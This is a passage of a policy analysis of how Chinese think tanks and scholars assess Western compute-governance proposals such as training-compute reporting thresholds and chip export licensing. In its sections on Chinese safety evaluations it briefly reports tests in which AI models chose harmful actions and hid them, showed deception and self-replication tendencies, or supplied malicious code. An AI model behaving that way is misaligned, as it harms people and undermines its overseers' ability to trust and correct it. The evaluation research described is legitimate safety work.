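# How Chinese think tanks and academics read Western compute governance proposals

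## The Western proposals and the Chinese institutions that assess them

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through "compute", meaning the computing power that trains and runs it and the chips that supply that power. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of the most important AI chips to Chinese organisations. Western governments and researchers have since proposed many further measures: duties to report large training runs, licences for chip exports, identity checks on people who rent computing power, devices that show where a chip is, and agreed limits on training. Some advocates of these measures want to prevent disasters that would hurt every country, some want to keep China behind in AI, and many want both.

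Chinese research institutes can read such a measure as containment (遏制 or 遏压), an attempt to hold back China's technological development, as a safety measure that China might join or match, or as a mixture of the two. The difference matters outside China too, because a limit on dangerous training that Chinese developers refuse to observe would restrict only their competitors.

### Why compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for compute governance. Its nineteen authors, who worked at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, credit T. Hwang with an early version of the idea in 2018. The paper starts from the three technical inputs to an AI system: data, algorithms and compute. The size of a training run is its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP). For notable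 systems, that total doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years. A frontier model, one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, therefore needs so much hardware that few organisations can afford it.

Compute has four properties that make it easier to govern than the other inputs:

- Outsiders can detect it. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in one place. Sastry and colleagues estimate that one Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and buildings of that kind need permits and show up on satellite images.
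- Its owner can exclude people from it. Whoever holds the chips can cut a user off, whereas nobody can recall a published algorithm. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.
- Regulators can quantify it. They can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. No comparable measure exists for the talent of researchers.
- Very few firms make it. ASML in the Netherlands is the only manufacturer of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-centre graphics processors.

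Most industries face rules on harmful use, but Sastry and colleagues argue for intervening before an AI model exists, because a finished model is hard to track. A single copy runs on relatively little hardware, and thieves can steal the files or a developer can publish them. Training is easier to see because it is a much larger operation.

For a Chinese reader, the last of the four properties, the concentration of supply, changes the meaning of the others. Satellites can photograph data centres in the United States as well as in China, and anyone can make calculations from chip numbers. But none of the three dominant firms is in mainland China, so for now Washington and its partners hold the power to exclude. Arguing that compute is governable therefore also means arguing that the United States can govern China's share of it.

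Sastry and colleagues are open about this. Their survey of compute governance as it already exists puts export controls next to domestic subsidies and reporting duties, and it describes the controls as an effort to slow the technological advance of adversaries. They add that they are not calling the controls wise or effective. They also warn that denying chips to a country raises tension and strengthens its incentive to make its own, and they mention the 7-nanometre chip that appeared in Huawei's phones. (Other analysts, they note, reply that China was pursuing independence in chips long before 2022.)

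The paper also concedes technical weaknesses. Training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations, so any fixed threshold goes out of date. Some narrow models, in biology for instance, may be dangerous at small scale. An inspector who has found a data centre still doesn't know what is running inside it.

### Five kinds of proposal

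The proposals that Chinese analysts discuss fall into five groups, with different origins.

- **Reporting thresholds.** A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer has legal duties, such as reporting to a regulator, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set a well-known one. It began mainly as a safety measure, with national security close behind.
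- **Chip licensing by country and quantity.** The exporter needs a government licence, and the buyer's location and the size of the order decide whether it comes. This is export control from the start, and ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast episode on the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 (three tiers of countries, repeal announced that May), introduced the rule as a crackdown on smuggling.
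- **Customer checks.** A know-your-customer (KYC) rule obliges a seller of chips or cloud computing to establish who the customer is and, in some versions, what the customer will do. It has both origins: researchers proposed it to watch over frontier AI and also to close a gap in the export controls.
- **Location verification.** This is a technical check that a chip is in the country or site where its seller says it is, and the Chip Security Act, a pair of bills in the US Congress, would require it. The idea grew mostly out of export enforcement, although IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the American Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also expects it to make new kinds of governance possible.
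- **Slower training and verified limits.** Governments or companies would agree to slow frontier development or cap the compute in a training run, perhaps with the help of a hardware-enabled mechanism, which is a function built into a chip or its firmware that reports on, or restricts, how or where the chip is used. The idea began as a safety measure, but a cap that outsiders impose on one country alone would work as an export control.

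Customer checks show how hard it can be to separate safety motives from strategic ones. A Chinese company that cannot buy a restricted chip may be able to rent the same chip in a foreign data centre, and Sastry and colleagues say that earlier authors had proposed the executive order's know-your-customer (KYC) provision to close this gap. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) argues for such checks as a way to spot emerging risks early. It also says that any intervention must balance this aim against "maintaining US influence and industry power". A Chinese analyst who sees strategic intent in the scheme therefore has support in the text, but the safety argument is not false just because it is also strategically useful.

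### The institutions and their sponsors

A national directory listed 1,928 active think tanks in China in 2022, according to *Whispering advice, roaring praises* (2024), a study from the Berlin-based Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS). The number is partly a result of policy. *Think tanks with Chinese characteristics* (Zhou, 2023) describes thousands of launches after the government announced a think-tank strategy in 2013. The think tanks relevant to compute have very different sponsors.

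The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), a profile from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, and a note on the academy from *Original Source*, the translation site of the Washington think tank CSIS. CAICT writes white papers for officials and industry, takes part in technical trials, supplies experts to standards committees and contributed to the Cybersecurity Law. It also tests models, and Chinese companies could register for a first batch of assessments in 2026, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of the translation newsletter ChinAI. Of all these bodies, CAICT is probably the closest to the part of government that would administer a reporting duty in China. But DigiChina adds that CAICT's white papers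 were also a way for the ministry to claim authority at the expense of rival agencies, so a CAICT report may carry the view of one ministry rather than the whole government.

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR) studies foreign affairs, especially the United States, and is linked to the Ministry of State Security, China's main foreign intelligence agency. CICIR's website did not mention the link when the US government's Open Source Center examined it. The center's *Profile of MSS-Affiliated PRC Foreign Policy Think Tank CICIR* (2011) found a rare acknowledgement in official media, a 2009 magazine article from the Xinhua news agency that called the institute subordinate to the ministry. Some of the more colourful details come from sensationalist Hong Kong monthlies. Hong Kong media also reported that Geng Huichang, minister of state security from 2007, had been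 CICIR's president in the early 1990s. CSIS now states without qualification that the institute is under the ministry. The affiliation looks solid, but CICIR's day-to-day work for the ministry is much less clear. Its stated audiences are "relevant government departments", academic readers and foreign scholars.

The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing has a more diplomatic character. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, leads it, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). CISS has long held Track II dialogues (talks between experts who do not formally represent their governments) with American think tanks on AI and national security. Tsinghua also houses the Institute for AI International Governance under Xue Lan, who advises the State Council (China's cabinet).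 The computer scientist Andrew Yao, who has warned publicly that AI could eliminate humanity, is also at Tsinghua. The centres belong to a university rather than a ministry, but they are only modestly independent of the government. University presidents in China are generally Communist Party officials, as Singer and colleagues point out, and research priorities stay in line with national ones.

Fu and Xue are also among the people behind the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presented itself in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues found that it was a network of existing bodies. They could not identify any staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. Its main function was to represent China abroad. Fu says the government supported its creation, but its precise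 relationship with the government is unclear. Two members have a direct stake in chips. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is on the US Entity List, a trade blacklist, and CCID, a research centre under the industry ministry, coordinates bodies that include the national semiconductor association.

Two of the institutions are in Shanghai. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute and a member of the association. It builds and evaluates AI systems, so its main audience is technical. The newer Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) at Fudan University says it opened at the World AI Conference in July 2025 with strong support from the Shanghai municipal government, and that it wants to reach scholars, officials and companies abroad, including in the Global South. Alibaba's cloud business co-organised one of its forums, and CGAIG's report on the event lists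 the UN's technology envoy among the guests.

The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) is a large state academy that answers directly to the State Council. Its scholars write for the leadership and for other academics on a wide range of subjects. The Open Source Center reports that a 2006 ranking placed CASS first among Chinese think tanks for influence, though CASS co-sponsored the forum that drew up the ranking.

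Concordia AI, also in Beijing, is independent of the ministries and universities. It convenes experts, evaluates models and publishes *AI Safety in China*, an English newsletter for foreign readers. It also wrote a risk-management framework with Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse.

### How much a text reveals about official thinking

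Not everything an officially sponsored think tank publishes is policy. According to MERICS, Chinese think tanks supply analysis to party-state officials who are still deliberating, and also explain and promote positions that officials already hold, at home and abroad. The same institute does both, and it is seldom clear which purpose a published article serves.

Advice may also never reach senior leaders. *China's Foreign Policy Research Institutes*, an older article, reports that their offices receive so many reports that secretaries decide which ones the leader sees, and authors hear back only occasionally. An essay in War on the Rocks adds that influence depends on whether the leadership wants the input, so even scholars far from the state can matter and well-placed ones may be ignored. CICIR's position under a powerful ministry is therefore a reason to read its work on compute with care,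 but not proof that anyone in the leadership has adopted its views.

The kind of text matters about as much as the institution that published it. An institutional report carries the organisation's name and has usually passed some internal review, so it is the best public evidence of a settled position. Which risks it ranks highest and what it omits can be more informative than how strongly it words its concerns. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that humans might lose control of very advanced AI, but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. An institute that ranks the problem this way has less reason to accept burdensome limits on training.

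A signed essay commits its author to a position and, more loosely, the institution that published it. Fu Ying announced the Chinese safety association in an English-language op-ed in the *South China Morning Post*, which is a good guide to what she wanted foreigners to hear. Journal articles have more room for reasoning, and academics may go further in them than officials would because they need to say something new. One outlet is CICIR's *Contemporary International Relations*, which CSIS catalogues among its sources. Another is CGAIG's journal, where the scholar Cai Cuihong and a co-author have written on how developing countries shape AI norms. A quotation in state media is the weakest evidence of what an expert thinks. It is better evidence of what the outlet wanted to circulate, because an editor chose the sentence and probably the subject.

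Readers who don't know Chinese also depend on what others choose to translate. Subscribers to the ChinAI newsletter vote on what it translates next, and it translated *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* because they voted for it. People who hope for cooperation have a motive to translate cooperative passages, while people who favour tighter controls have a motive to translate uncooperative ones. In Strategic Translation's *Understanding China's Establishment*, an interview on reading Chinese elite debate, one speaker compares the outsider to a Martian who watches a single minute of an American talk show. Nadège Rolland, a specialist on Chinese strategy, says in the same interview that judging how authoritative a voice is may be the trickiest part of her work. She starts with official statements and then moves to less official sources.

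Single words can also mislead. The Chinese term 安全 covers both "safety" and "security", so a sentence about AI 安全 may concern runaway systems, hacking or political stability. A discrepancy that bears directly on compute appears in the founding document of the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Singer and colleagues reproduce in both languages. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that could prove catastrophic, while the Chinese version calls only for early warning (预警). A reader of the English could easily conclude that the association supports thresholds, which the Chinese text never mentions. The Chinese text also refers to the means to 遏制 dangerous models. Here the word means "curb", but analysts also use it for the containment of China, so a search for it would turn up both uses.

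### Four questions for every text

Tone is a poor guide under these conditions, because a hostile article may leave room for agreement and a friendly one may concede nothing. Four questions get further:

1. Whom does the measure bind? A duty on American developers and a ban on Chinese buyers are different things, even if both count chips.
2. Who verifies compliance? It could be the US Commerce Department, the chip's manufacturer, an international body or each side checking the other.
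3. Could China apply the same measure to the United States? If it could, the measure has at least the makings of reciprocity, an arrangement in which both countries accept equivalent duties and each can check the other.
4. Does the author object to the instrument, or to who controls it? An analyst may oppose a tracking function in a chip because it could serve as a backdoor, a hidden means for someone other than the owner to reach or disable the device. Another may dislike only that Washington would hold the key.

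*The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), an essay from CGAIG at Fudan, examines a draft American licensing rule that never took effect. According to the essay, the draft would have bound buyers worldwide, including those in US allies. American officials would have handled verification, possibly by visiting data centres abroad, and the essay criticises the transparency requirement as largely one-way. China could hardly have imposed the same requirement on the United States, because the rule's force came from American jurisdiction over the chips. Beijing has leverage through raw materials for chipmaking, but this does not give it information about American training runs. Sastry and colleagues note that it has already imposed retaliatory controls on these materials.

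CGAIG accepts the technical premise, since it says that a project in the rule's top tier could train today's most advanced models. It mainly criticises the United States' position as gatekeeper and the commercial secrets that everyone else would have to hand over. Letting Chinese inspectors visit American data centres on the same terms would answer much of this criticism, but it would not answer an objection that chip counts measure the wrong thing.

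## Reporting thresholds based on training compute

A reporting threshold is the mildest of the Western proposals. It doesn't stop anyone from buying chips or training a model. Current laws mainly require developers above the threshold to report and to explain how they manage the risks. This duty falls first on American companies, because they train the largest models. An institution that objects only to American control over chips therefore has little reason to oppose the measure, unlike one that objects to compute governance in general.

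### The thresholds in law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set its main reporting threshold at 10^26 operations. A company that trained a general-purpose model using more than that had to notify the federal government, disclose who held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a finished model) and describe how it protected them from theft. The threshold for models trained on biological sequence data was 10^23, a thousand times lower, according to *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025).

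The order also required reports on very large computing clusters. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the threshold as 10^20 operations per second, combined with networking above 100 gigabits per second. At full theoretical speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. The government would therefore have received reports on both the cluster and the training run for a large project. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

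The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold, 10^25. A general-purpose model above it is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so counts as posing systemic risk. The provider can contest this with evidence, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that providers of systemic-risk models must notify the Commission, including providers of open-source models, who are exempt from some of the Act's lighter duties. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against hackers and attack it themselves to find its weaknesses (red-teaming). A much lower threshold, 10^23, helps to identify which models are general-purpose. Providers of general-purpose models must mainly document their models and comply with copyright law.

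These duties have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). The EU's July 2026 amendment to the Act postponed many other obligations but left these on schedule, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Some US states have kept the compute threshold from the federal executive order, which is no longer in force. California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and all three apply their heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The main duties under California's law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, are to publish a safety framework, publish a report before releasing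 a new frontier model, send assessments of catastrophic risk to the state's emergency office and report critical safety incidents, according to Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The Illinois law takes effect on the same day and also requires audits, although many of its obligations begin only in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026).

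The measure has American opponents too. A Utah bill with the same threshold died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In Congress, the proposed FRONTIER Act would apply the 10^26 threshold nationally. Its July 2026 text would have barred states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, but in November one of its sponsors released an outline that would let state laws stand if they are more protective, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The Act had not become law by the end of November.

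None of these thresholds depends on a developer's nationality. The EU duties apply to any company that puts a model on the European market. New York's law covers frontier models that operate wholly or partly in the state, according to IRMI, an American insurance publisher. A Chinese company with a large enough model and customers in those places would owe the same reports as an American one, though the heaviest American duties apply only to companies with enough revenue.

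### Where Chinese models fall

Outsiders can estimate the size of a training run with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter in use, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameter takes roughly four more, for a total of about six.

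DeepSeek-V3, which the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The calculation is therefore:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute is a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about a thirtieth of the American threshold. It is well above the EU's 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models, so V3 would still count as one in Europe. Mistakenly using all 671 billion parameters in the calculation would give about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold.

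Two other models with public figures are useful comparisons for V3. Zhipu released the Chinese model GLM-5 in February 2026, and Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10^24 | No | No |
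| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

The Llama figure matches an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR, which Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites. GLM-5 is newer and far more capable than Llama, but only Llama exceeds the EU compute threshold for stricter rules.

The formula gives a low estimate because it leaves out reinforcement learning and other training after the main run. California's law counts that later training. GLM-5 would need only about half as much compute again to cross the EU threshold of 10^25, so it is less certain than V3 to fall below it.

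Chinese developers may not stay below the thresholds for long. A developer that started from V3's total and doubled its training compute every six months, the rate Sastry and colleagues give, would pass 10^25 in about ten months and 10^26 in about two and a half years. GLM-5 came out fourteen months after V3 with only twice the compute, so compute grew more slowly than that between these two leading Chinese models. The shortage of advanced chips is probably part of the reason. If so, American export controls have helped keep Chinese models below the thresholds for Western reporting duties.

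For now, then, the thresholds cost Chinese developers very little. They also tell Western regulators very little about Chinese AI.

### Technical criticism

Western specialists have criticised the thresholds heavily, mostly for reasons unrelated to China. Sastry and colleagues concede that training compute is only a rough proxy, an objection that also appears in Digital Magazin. Ansari considers three assumptions behind the EU threshold problematic: that someone can reliably measure or report training compute, that the threshold separates riskier models from safer ones, and that it will continue to do so as the field advances.

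An outdated threshold is the easiest of these problems to fix. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the European threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. The Commission already has the power to change the threshold, though the Act contains no formula for updating it automatically. Liu Chong, a Chinese security analyst, doubts that any single fixed threshold can work.

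Ansari finds that neither the EU nor the United States has a technical way to independently check the compute figures that developers report. A developer could also stay under a threshold by splitting its training between places, or by distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a larger one. These problems are tolerable within one country, where a regulator can demand records and punish a company that lies, but they are much more serious between countries. Even if China copied California's law, neither government could tell whether the other's developers were reporting honestly.

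A Chinese analyst can make any of these points without alleging containment. The proxy objection is as much a European argument as a Chinese one, so counting it as political hostility would be a mistake.

### CAICT tests models and ranks risks

In its November 2025 safety report, CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, ranks AI risks by how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and how mature the technology is. The ranking does not take into account the size of a training run. Serious harms that are likely and already visible in current systems come first. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries are a medium priority because they are likely but less severe. Applications still at the proof-of-concept stage can be addressed later.

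Concordia AI's summary of the report mentions no compute threshold, Western or Chinese, and neither do ChinAI's accounts of CAICT's 2025 work. Summaries leave things out, so this is only weak evidence that CAICT did not discuss thresholds, and no evidence that it rejects them. If CAICT did not discuss them, ignorance of foreign practice is unlikely to be the reason. CAICT's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report* has four authors, who come from the academy, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, and ChinAI notes how closely they follow work abroad. They cite a German study of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), an international list of software vulnerabilities and Stanford's AI Index.

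CAICT puts most of its effort into testing. In July 2025 it published assessments of 15 open-source coding models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek, according to ChinAI (2026). It rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable. Concordia AI reports that people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and that 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without changes. The models resisted only 53.7 percent of requests to rewrite code for malicious purposes.

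A compute threshold would have sorted these models by the size of their training runs. CAICT sorted them by what they did when somebody asked for malware, which is much closer to the harm that a regulator cares about. Its method also covers changes that barely register in FLOP. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training V3 further, at a small fraction of the original cost. CAICT and Ant Group then found sensitive content in 6 percent of R1's reasoning processes and called this a new type of risk. (Sensitive content in China includes political material, so the figure is partly about censorship.)

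In February 2026 CAICT extended its benchmark to what it calls frontier safety: self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes this as the most comprehensive overhaul so far, but adds that the tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new categories. CAICT publishes most results without naming the models, so outsiders can't tell from them which two coding models were high risk.

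CAICT has been willing to borrow Western methods, but for guidance on voluntary safety commitments it turned to companies' capability tests rather than to regulation by compute. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, endorsed voluntary commitments from the AI Industry Alliance, which works closely with CAICT. CAICT then asked the companies to explain how they were carrying out the commitments and encouraged them to share their methods for evaluating risk. It referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). Both documents tie a company's safeguards mainly to what its models can do.

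CAICT's report gives loss of control a medium-to-low priority but calls for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. A reporting threshold would fit that part of the report, since a duty to report the largest training runs is a form of monitoring that requires little effort. Nothing in the report's reasoning rules it out.

### Legal scholars and Tsinghua researchers

Chinese lawyers are familiar with compute thresholds. Siddiqui and colleagues found that scholars' drafts of a Chinese AI law would make registration or licensing depend on a model's capability or compute. More recent legal writing focuses on the dangers that such thresholds are meant to detect.

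Zhou Hui of CASS, who led the drafting of one model law, argued in a 2025 journal essay that the State Council should have the power to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. He wants strict triggering criteria to prevent abuse, but Concordia AI's account gives no numbers for them. A compute threshold could be one criterion because it is easy to state in advance. It would be a crude basis for stopping a project, though, and Zhou's concern about abuse suggests he would want other criteria as well.

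Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, of Tongji University's law school in Shanghai, come closer to borrowing the Western method. According to Concordia AI, they studied how the United States and the EU regulate open-source AI and then proposed three tiers for China. The lowest tier is for models with low capability or restricted distribution, the middle tier is for dual-use models whose spread can still be controlled, and the highest is for very capable models that would pose serious threats if used maliciously. The tiers keep the European idea that duties should rise with risk, but they sort models by capability and diffusion, and training compute can't measure diffusion. A moderately large model that anyone can download may be more dangerous than a larger one on a company's own servers.

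The paper says open-source models don't urgently need regulation yet, but that this could change quickly if capabilities jump. It recommends a permanent centre to assess them. Its argument is about administration and risk, and Concordia AI's summary contains no complaint that Western rules are aimed at China.

Zhang Linghan directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law. According to ChinAI, she told the Simon Institute in an interview that frontier regulation in China does not require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government. Reporting is therefore already part of the Chinese approach, and a threshold would set when developers had to report.

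Work from Tsinghua is relevant to whether thresholds should be based on capability or compute, although it doesn't assess the Western thresholds. Zhang Yaqin, a Tsinghua professor, warned in a December 2025 lecture that the threat of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse had already risen from low to medium, and that deception by models was becoming more prominent. Xu Wei, also of Tsinghua, was a senior author on a 2025 paper that tested 12 language models on 14,400 simulated decisions in scenarios such as wars and pandemics. According to Concordia AI's summary, many models chose harmful actions and then tried to cover them up, and models with stronger reasoning were often riskier. These results support the idea that danger grows with capability, but they offer less support for thresholds based on training compute, because developers can improve a model's reasoning without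 another huge training run.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

The most systematic Chinese scheme is the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, which Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It has six steps for developers: identify the risks, set thresholds for them, analyse the model, compare the results with the thresholds, reduce the risks, and oversee the whole process.

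A companion test report covers seven areas. They are cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research and development, strategic deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. Each risk can have a red line, which marks an intolerable level of danger, and a yellow line, which gives early warning. The lines create three zones:

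- Green: the developer can deploy the model normally and keeps monitoring it.
- Yellow: the developer needs stronger safeguards and must control deployment.
- Red: the developer suspends development, deployment or both.

Evaluators assign a model to a zone based on the environment where it will run, the source of the threat (a criminal, for instance, or the model itself) and the capability that would make the harm possible. Training compute isn't one of these factors, so a small model can in principle cross a red line and a very large one can stay in the green zone.

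No model crossed a red line in the 2025 tests, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, and some reasoning models were in it for deception or self-replication. The evaluators could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. An updated test report in early 2026 used harder scenarios to re-examine five of these areas.

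PACEbench, a benchmark from Shanghai AI Laboratory and two partner institutions, is one such evaluation. It places a model in a simulated network of several machines, doesn't reveal which ones are vulnerable, and adds real defences. According to Concordia AI, the seven frontier models in its first trial could exploit some single weaknesses but did much worse on complex networks, and none got past defences such as a web application firewall. The researchers concluded that current models did not yet pose a significant threat in real cyber offence. That conclusion covers the models of 2025 and can't safely be applied to later ones. Such tests therefore have to be repeated for new models, which a threshold set at a fixed number of operations doesn't require.

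The framework is stricter than the Western thresholds, but it is voluntary. A developer that crosses one of its red lines is supposed to stop, whereas California requires a developer that crosses 10^26 operations to publish and report, and can punish companies that ignore the law.

The people behind these tests now have a say in national standards. In March 2026 TC260, China's main standards body for AI safety, set up a dedicated working group under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, with CAICT's Wei Kai among the vice-chairs. According to Concordia AI, Zhou proposed exploring international mutual recognition of evaluation results at the group's first meeting. TC260's priorities for 2026 include security grades for AI applications, safety guardrails and the safety of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own), but not a compute threshold.

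### Capability tests and compute thresholds together

Someone who prefers capability tests can still support compute thresholds, because the two serve different purposes. Before a training run starts, a developer knows roughly how large it will be, since the developer has to reserve the chips and pay for the electricity. The developer can test the model's abilities only after at least part of the training is done, when the weights already exist and can be stolen. European law therefore uses compute to decide who must carry out thorough tests, and relies on those tests to assess what the model can do.

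The preference becomes a rejection only if compute thresholds identify the wrong models. There is a reasonable case that they do in China, where developers have learned to do a lot with limited hardware. If Chinese regulators had relied only on the 10^25 threshold, they would have missed DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5. A threshold of 10^24 would cover both, but also many less capable models.

Testing every model is expensive, requires access to each one, and is reliable only if models show their real abilities when tested. The deception that Xu Wei and his co-authors observed makes that less certain. A compute figure does not help detect deception, but it has the advantage of not depending on the model's behaviour.

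The Chinese evidence fits better with complementing compute thresholds than with rejecting them. CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory have built tests without arguing that a compute filter would be harmful, and the draft laws mention both capability and compute. As Concordia AI, ChinAI, and Siddiqui and colleagues describe them, none of these texts presents a reporting threshold as containment. But Chinese institutions show no enthusiasm for thresholds either. They have put people and money into evaluations, and nothing comparable into counting FLOP.

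### A comparison of US and Chinese documents

Siddiqui and colleagues tested most directly whether Chinese and American approaches overlap. In April 2024 they collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including national regulations, technical standards, company white papers and papers that accompanied new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read them in the original, extracted 430 passages and labelled each by the risk or form of governance it discussed, using a taxonomy adapted from Georgetown University's.

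Two authors then independently graded the overlap on each topic. "Strong" meant that most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" that there was some common understanding alongside important differences, and "weak" that most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or priorities. They settled disagreements by discussion but did not calculate a statistical measure of their agreement, so the grades are expert judgements rather than measurements.

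Licensing and registration was rated moderate. The main American evidence was Biden's executive order, with its thresholds of 10^26 and 10^23 operations, and the Chinese evidence was an existing registration system and the scholars' draft laws. Under the existing system, providers of recommendation, synthetic-media and generative AI services must file their algorithms and security assessments with the Cyberspace Administration of China if the services can mobilise the public. A powerful model that a company keeps for its own use might never trigger that duty, though it would trigger a compute threshold.

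The study recommends Track II dialogues to compare compute thresholds and registration systems and exchange lessons from using them. This is sensible and would be easier to arrange than a treaty. But "moderate" probably overstates the agreement between the two governments. Trump has since revoked the order that supplied much of the American evidence, and the study deliberately excluded state laws, where the 10^26 threshold now has legal force. The Chinese evidence for compute thresholds came from scholars' non-binding drafts. The study also excluded think-tank reports, so its result can't be taken as the view of CAICT or the Tsinghua centres.

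Siddiqui and colleagues also rated the overlap on "input controls", which they define as restrictions or conditions on the sale, distribution or use of data or computing resources, as weak. They don't explain this rating in detail because they analysed only the topics with strong or moderate overlap, and the category covers data as well as chips. Still, the two grades suggest that Chinese and American documents are further apart on control over compute than on registering what developers do with it. A developer that passes a reporting threshold can file its report and continue training, whereas an input control can prevent a buyer from getting the hardware at all. American export licensing, with tiers set by the number of chips in an order, is an input control.

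## Licensing AI chips by country and quantity

Chinese analysts object much more to chip licensing than to reporting duties. The United States has twice planned to extend its licensing of AI chips to nearly the whole world. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted buyers mainly by country, while a draft of March 2026 sorted them by order size. The government never enforced the rule or issued the draft, but both prompted Chinese analysts to say what they think American chip policy is for.

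### Three tiers of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, published the AI Diffusion Rule in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence for advanced AI chips sent anywhere in the world, then relaxed the requirement according to the buyer's country. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* explains the three tiers:

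- The top tier held 18 allies, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and the Netherlands. They could buy advanced chips almost freely.
- The middle tier held most of the world. India, Israel and Switzerland were in it alongside Yemen, and so were Poland and the Baltic states, despite their NATO membership. Each country had a cap.
- The bottom tier held countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS would presume that it should refuse their applications.

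The rule capped each middle-tier country at the equivalent of 49,901 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027, which CSIS prices at about $1.25 billion. The cap was based on processing power rather than the number of chips, so each newer chip used up more of the allowance. CSIS calculates that 50,000 H100s equal about 13,200 of Nvidia's later GB300s.

A rough calculation shows how much training the cap allowed. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second, and a large training run might achieve 40 percent of that. If a country put its whole allowance into one run, it would reach 10^26 FLOP, the American reporting threshold, in about two months:

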